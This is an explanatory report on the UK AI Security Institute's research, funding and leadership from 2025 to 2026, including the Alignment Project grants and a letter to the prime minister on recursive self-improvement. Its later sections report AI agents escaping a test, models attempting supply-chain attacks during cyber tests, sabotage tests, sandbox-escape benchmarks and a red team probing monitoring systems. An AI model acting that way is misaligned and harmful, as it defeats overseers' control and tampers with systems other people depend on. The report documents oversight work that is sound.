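On 30 July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the fund's other backers as the Canadian AI safety institute, the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and several philanthropic and private funders. Applicants could ask for up to £1 million each. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered capital for start-ups.

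The seven advisers included Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. They also included a psychologist, because the fund wanted ideas from many disciplines. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the organisers deliberately chose areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". They shared that community's worries about advanced AI but thought it had been looking for solutions in too few areas.

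More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the organisers assessed them for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 awards, about one for every 13 applications.

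By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. The new money included £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent ideas pursued outside the leading companies. Its contribution made up about a fifth of the fund, which is run by an institute that tests OpenAI's models. The money went to outside researchers, but it gave the institute another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

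AISI described three of the projects in detail. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI systems, including the question of what they should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. These were plans, since the grants had only just begun. Bengio was an adviser to the fund, so LawZero's award may have involved a conflict of interest. The institute should say whether he had any part in the decision.

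The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it did not take place. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year. It reported a first round of more than £27 million for over 60 projects and said the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

### Irving leaves

In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the alignment team were starting a non-profit with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They first called it Sequent, then Resolution. Resolution named Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts among its founders and said more of the institute's alignment researchers would join them. It planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in Berkeley.

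The founders thought that AI companies relied too much on experiments with existing models, which might not show how a much more capable system would behave. They wanted to combine theory with experiments and use AI to do much of the research. They also wanted to be free to speak out if they found that alignment was harder than the companies hoped.

Irving spoke of his time at the institute in the past tense in an interview on 29 June, which Reed (2026) published in August as *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. The AI Security Institute's November 2026 list of leaders does not include him. But he told Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profit organisations, because governments have access to national security expertise and often listen only to other governments.

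The institute has continued its alignment research without him and still lists alignment among its research areas. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* advertised for someone to lead the alignment team's work on the risks of AI agents, and for researchers to join an "Alignment Red Team". These posts appear to involve studying and testing AI systems more than the mathematics of debate, although a few vacancies are weak evidence about the whole programme.

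### Who asked for alignment research?

The institute already had permission to work on alignment when Irving joined. Matt Clifford had proposed in March 2023 that the government support alignment research, which he said the market undersupplied. The founding paper made research one of the institute's three functions and referred to "fundamental AI safety research". The Bletchley Declaration's listed concerns included a loss of control over systems that do not follow human intentions.

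Before April 2024, no minister appears to have publicly asked for the kind of work Irving did at the institute, whether an alignment team, safety cases or research on debate. The founding paper's wording could also have covered better tests, and in February 2024 Hogarth described the institute's planned "foundational AI safety research" as a way to develop tools for measuring AI systems and their risks. At Bletchley, governments agreed to study frontier risks and develop tests, but not to look for better ways of training AI.

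Ministers gave their support after the researchers had written their agenda, and it helped the institute raise money and attract partners. At the launch of the Alignment Project, Peter Kyle said that alignment had been central to the institute's work "since day one". That is hard to reconcile with Irving's recollection that most of the technical work in April 2024 was evaluation, or with Pfau's description of the alignment team as new. In February 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also praised the project. Narayan argued that alignment would help people trust AI and so adopt it, much as earlier ministers had argued about safety in general.

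Interest in alignment was also growing elsewhere, so it is harder to credit one person. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch. AI companies had their own alignment teams, and more capable models made the problem look more urgent. The institute might well have started an alignment programme by 2025 even under a different chief scientist.

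Another chief scientist would have been much less likely to build the programme around debate. Irving had worked on the method since 2018, and he helped write both the repair to it and the safety case that used it. His background therefore explains the programme's content better than its existence. It may also explain the timing, since he began mapping arguments about loss of control soon after he arrived, before ministers took a public interest in alignment.

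His departure also helps test whether the programme depended on particular staff. If it did, it should have shrunk or changed when they left, and there are some signs of this. Several of the theorists went to Resolution, and the second round of grants did not go ahead. But the government abolished the institute's department the following month, which could have disrupted any grant scheme. The institute may also have decided that its own fund was less needed because other money had become available. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a charitable grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

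## October 2025 to December 2026: new leaders from intelligence and Downing Street

The institute changed director twice in about a year. Adam Beaumont arrived from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, in autumn 2025, and Henry de Zoete, formerly Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, replaced him in August 2026. Over the same period the institute published much more about hacking and about AI agents that act without permission. The capabilities of the newest models explain this growth better than either director's career does, but the institute could respond quickly because its staff had been working on both problems for years.

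### The changes at the top

| Date | Change | Background |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Jade Leung, chief technology officer, also becomes the prime minister's AI adviser | AI governance at OpenAI |
| Autumn 2025 | Adam Beaumont becomes interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ |
| August 2026 | Henry de Zoete becomes director | Technology investor and government adviser |
| August 2026 | Nate Burnikell becomes chief strategy officer | Civil servant, at the institute since it began |
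| September 2026 | Leung gives up both full-time jobs and becomes vice-chair | As above |
| By November 2026 | Pawan Mudigonda is a research director | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |

Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. Transformer wrote in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that his appointment "appears to cement" the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont stated a broader aim, to make the institute a lasting authority on AI security, and said that nobody yet knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years. He replaced Oliver Ilott, who had moved up to oversee AI across the technology department, and returned to GCHQ the following summer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

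Neither of the men now in charge of direction and strategy has been an AI researcher, but Burnikell previously managed the institute's research teams as deputy director. In November 2026, five months after Geoffrey Irving left, the AI Security Institute named two research directors, Mudigonda and the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Mudigonda had worked on AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to invent and improve algorithms.

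Leung's two jobs make it harder to tell staff influence from ministerial direction. For more than a year she advised two prime ministers on AI, Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham, while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. In May 2026 she told The Star that the pace of the technology, compared with that of governments, kept her up at night. If the prime minister and the institute agreed on something that year, she may have persuaded both. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she stepped back because of personal circumstances.

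The directors also tended to change when ministers did. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary shortly before Beaumont's appointment became public. De Zoete took over a month after Burnham became prime minister. This makes it hard to separate the effects of a new director from those of new ministers.

### What the institute lists and what it publishes

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's research agenda listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (such as biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. By November 2026 the institute's seven examples of its research areas still included cyber misuse, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience, along with safeguards, alignment and control. The examples did not include dual-use science or criminal misuse.

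The two lists differ less than they appear to. The 2025 agenda had listed alignment and control as solutions, separately from the risks, and the institute had been testing safeguards since 2024. The institute has also continued its research on biology, and on 26 October 2026 it published two studies of AI models designed for biology. One found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for models that anyone can download, but that further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information.

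Some teams have appeared or changed their names. The AI Security Institute now files its older posts on safeguards under "Red Team", together with tests of whether models misbehave of their own accord. In July 2026 it described a Control Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in the systems AI companies use to monitor their models internally. The label "Model Transparency" first appeared in May 2026, on a report about whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. No post has carried the label "Safety Cases" since February 2025, so that work had become less prominent before Beaumont arrived. These labels show what each team published and are only a rough guide to its size.

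The table shows the number of posts on AISI's blog in the year before October 2025 and the year after, counted in December 2026. Many posts have no area label, so each one is counted under a single main subject, based on its title and summary.

| Main subject | October 2024 to September 2025 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and defence | 1 | 9 |
| Autonomy, alignment and control | 4 | 14 |
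| Safeguards and attacks on models | 5 | 2 |
| Influence, crime and society | 5 | 7 |
| Chemistry, biology and other science | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 8 | 7 |
| Partnerships, general tests and news | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | **30** | **48** |

The first two subjects together rose from a sixth of the posts to nearly half. Some posts could go in either row, such as one about models cheating in cyber tests, which counts here under autonomy, alignment and control. The first year also included joint tests of Claude and o1 that covered several subjects, so the single cyber post understates the institute's cyber work that year. The institute may also keep some biology findings private, as it did with its chemistry and biology questions in 2024.

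Research on influence and society made up roughly the same share of the institute's research under Beaumont as before. It included a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on whether AI makes people more productive at common tasks, and an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use. A director who wanted a purely national security programme would have had little reason to approve either. None of the 48 titles and summaries mentions bias or discrimination.

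The timing also makes it less likely that Beaumont was the main cause of the growth in cyber research. All nine cyber posts appeared after 19 February 2026, about five months after he joined. He could have commissioned some of them, since such studies take months, but the institute was already running cyber tests before he joined. Most of the posts appeared around April or later, when everyone in the field was paying more attention to hacking.

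### Models that hack and agents that escape

By late March 2026 the institute had tested seven language models on two simulated networks, to see whether they could carry out an attack from start to finish. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed its developer, Anthropic, and found that it performed significantly better on these long attacks. Ministers quickly used the result. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the institute's analysis of Mythos. In the letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told businesses that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models could now do some of the work that had required their skills.

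The institute now also estimates that models are improving faster than it first found. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute initially found that the length of cyber task a model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was under five months. Starting from a one-hour task, models would be able to complete tasks of about 2.8 hours after a year if the length doubled every eight months, or about 5.3 hours if it doubled every five.

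Then AI agents began attacking real targets during tests. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that by September MPs were asking Narayan, the AI minister, for an update on the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test in July. In October the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the institute's own cyber tests. Such an attack means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It tightened the security of its tests and said more work remained.

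Outside events explain the growth of research on cyber attacks and autonomous agents in 2026 better than the arrival of a director from GCHQ does. Almost any group of AI testers would have done more of this work after a year like this. The American institute, which has different leaders and answers to a very different government, worked with the British one on a cyber test of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

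The institute was already studying misbehaving agents before the July incident. In March it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run them. In April it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation testing it and a human operator. The institute had planned to test for self-copying since its founding, and had hired people who knew how to run such tests.

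Outside events also influence an organisation only if someone there is paying attention to them. The year's news included sexualised images generated by Grok, and MPs and peers heard evidence that officials were using AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. The institute did not start testing models for discrimination in response. In 2025 ministers had ruled out work on bias, and no team at the institute specialised in it, though several were ready to study an escaped agent.

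### The letter to Burnham

According to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), Burnham became prime minister in the week of 20 July. He promoted Narayan to attend Cabinet in the same reorganisation that created the AI Taskforce. The government has said little publicly about what the taskforce does, but Leung's title of security adviser suggests that security is only part of its work. In September, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

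On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they described themselves as the institute's directors. Burnham read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript.

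In the first passage, the institute said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second, it said that "on the current course" AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but again stressed that it was "highly uncertain" about this.

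Burnham sounded more definite. He said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributes the first statement to the letter, but the transcript shows that Burnham said it himself after he had finished quoting from the letter.

With the letter, the AI Security Institute published a *Technical primer* for general readers. It says that AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. On some projects they propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The danger is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. AI could then gain new abilities in hacking or biology before anyone had measured them or developed protections. The institute also says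 there are reasons progress might slow.

This concern predates Burnham's government and the appointment of both recent directors. The founding paper in 2023 listed the ability to help create more powerful AI among the things to test. In 2024 the institute paid the research group Epoch AI to ask AI researchers when their work might be automated. The letter raised a long-standing research subject with the prime minister after the evidence for it had become stronger. The two institute leaders who signed it took the subject seriously, although they came from politics, business and the civil service rather than AI safety research.

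As well as hearing from the institute, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. He told MPs that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. Sunak had heard similar warnings from company heads and his own advisers in May 2023. By 2026, unlike in 2023, the government had more than 100 technical staff of its own to check what the companies said.

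Burnham has given the institute more work. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, evaluate models for companies that want independent testing, and help other countries. Burnham wants countries to agree that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and that AI should serve the public good. He suggested to MPs that some of these experts might work inside the companies. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

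These requests change how the government uses the institute's research more than what the institute studies. In April 2026 Narayan's written answer *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. By November the institute was also expected to help write standards. It had already moved in that direction on 12 October, when it set out the technical practices it thought frontier AI companies most urgently needed. De Zoete had been director for less than two months by then. His experience in Downing Street may have mattered more for this work than for the choice of research topics, though Burnham's G20 plans would have created a demand for standards under any director.

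### Too narrow or too weak?

Parliament has criticised the government's approach for two different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focuses mainly on harms AI already causes. It accepts that the government has taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. But it describes employers using AI to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and facial recognition being used in public places without people's consent. Many regulators deal with parts of the problem but none coordinates them, so people who are harmed may be unable to get redress.

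This is strong evidence against the government's usual argument that existing regulators can handle bias. The committee mainly proposes an AI Bill and a new regulator, which could examine how an employer or a prison uses its software. That would probably help the people affected more than asking the institute to test models for bias before release, but it would leave a gap in testing the underlying models, to which the institute has unusual access.

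Other MPs and peers are content with the subjects the institute studies but think it has too little power. In the Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said that the institute had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released "the model" anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed the institute had tested both models before launch. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeated a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this with Burnham in the Commons.

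The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants stronger powers. It recommended combining new legislation with a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The digital rights would give people protections and remedies, so this committee has also considered present-day harms.

Its chair, Liam Byrne, has also complained about the institute's accountability. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete on 7 September that MPs had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and were then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It appeared after former employees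 of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had made them leave, and after representatives of four leading AI companies.

Ministers' replies have varied over time. Westminster Brief records that when an MP called voluntary commitments insufficient, the minister pointed to existing rules on how organisations use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The following month it proposed powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems. These would answer some critics in the second group by making it easier for the institute to study the risks it already studies, but would not require it to test for discrimination.
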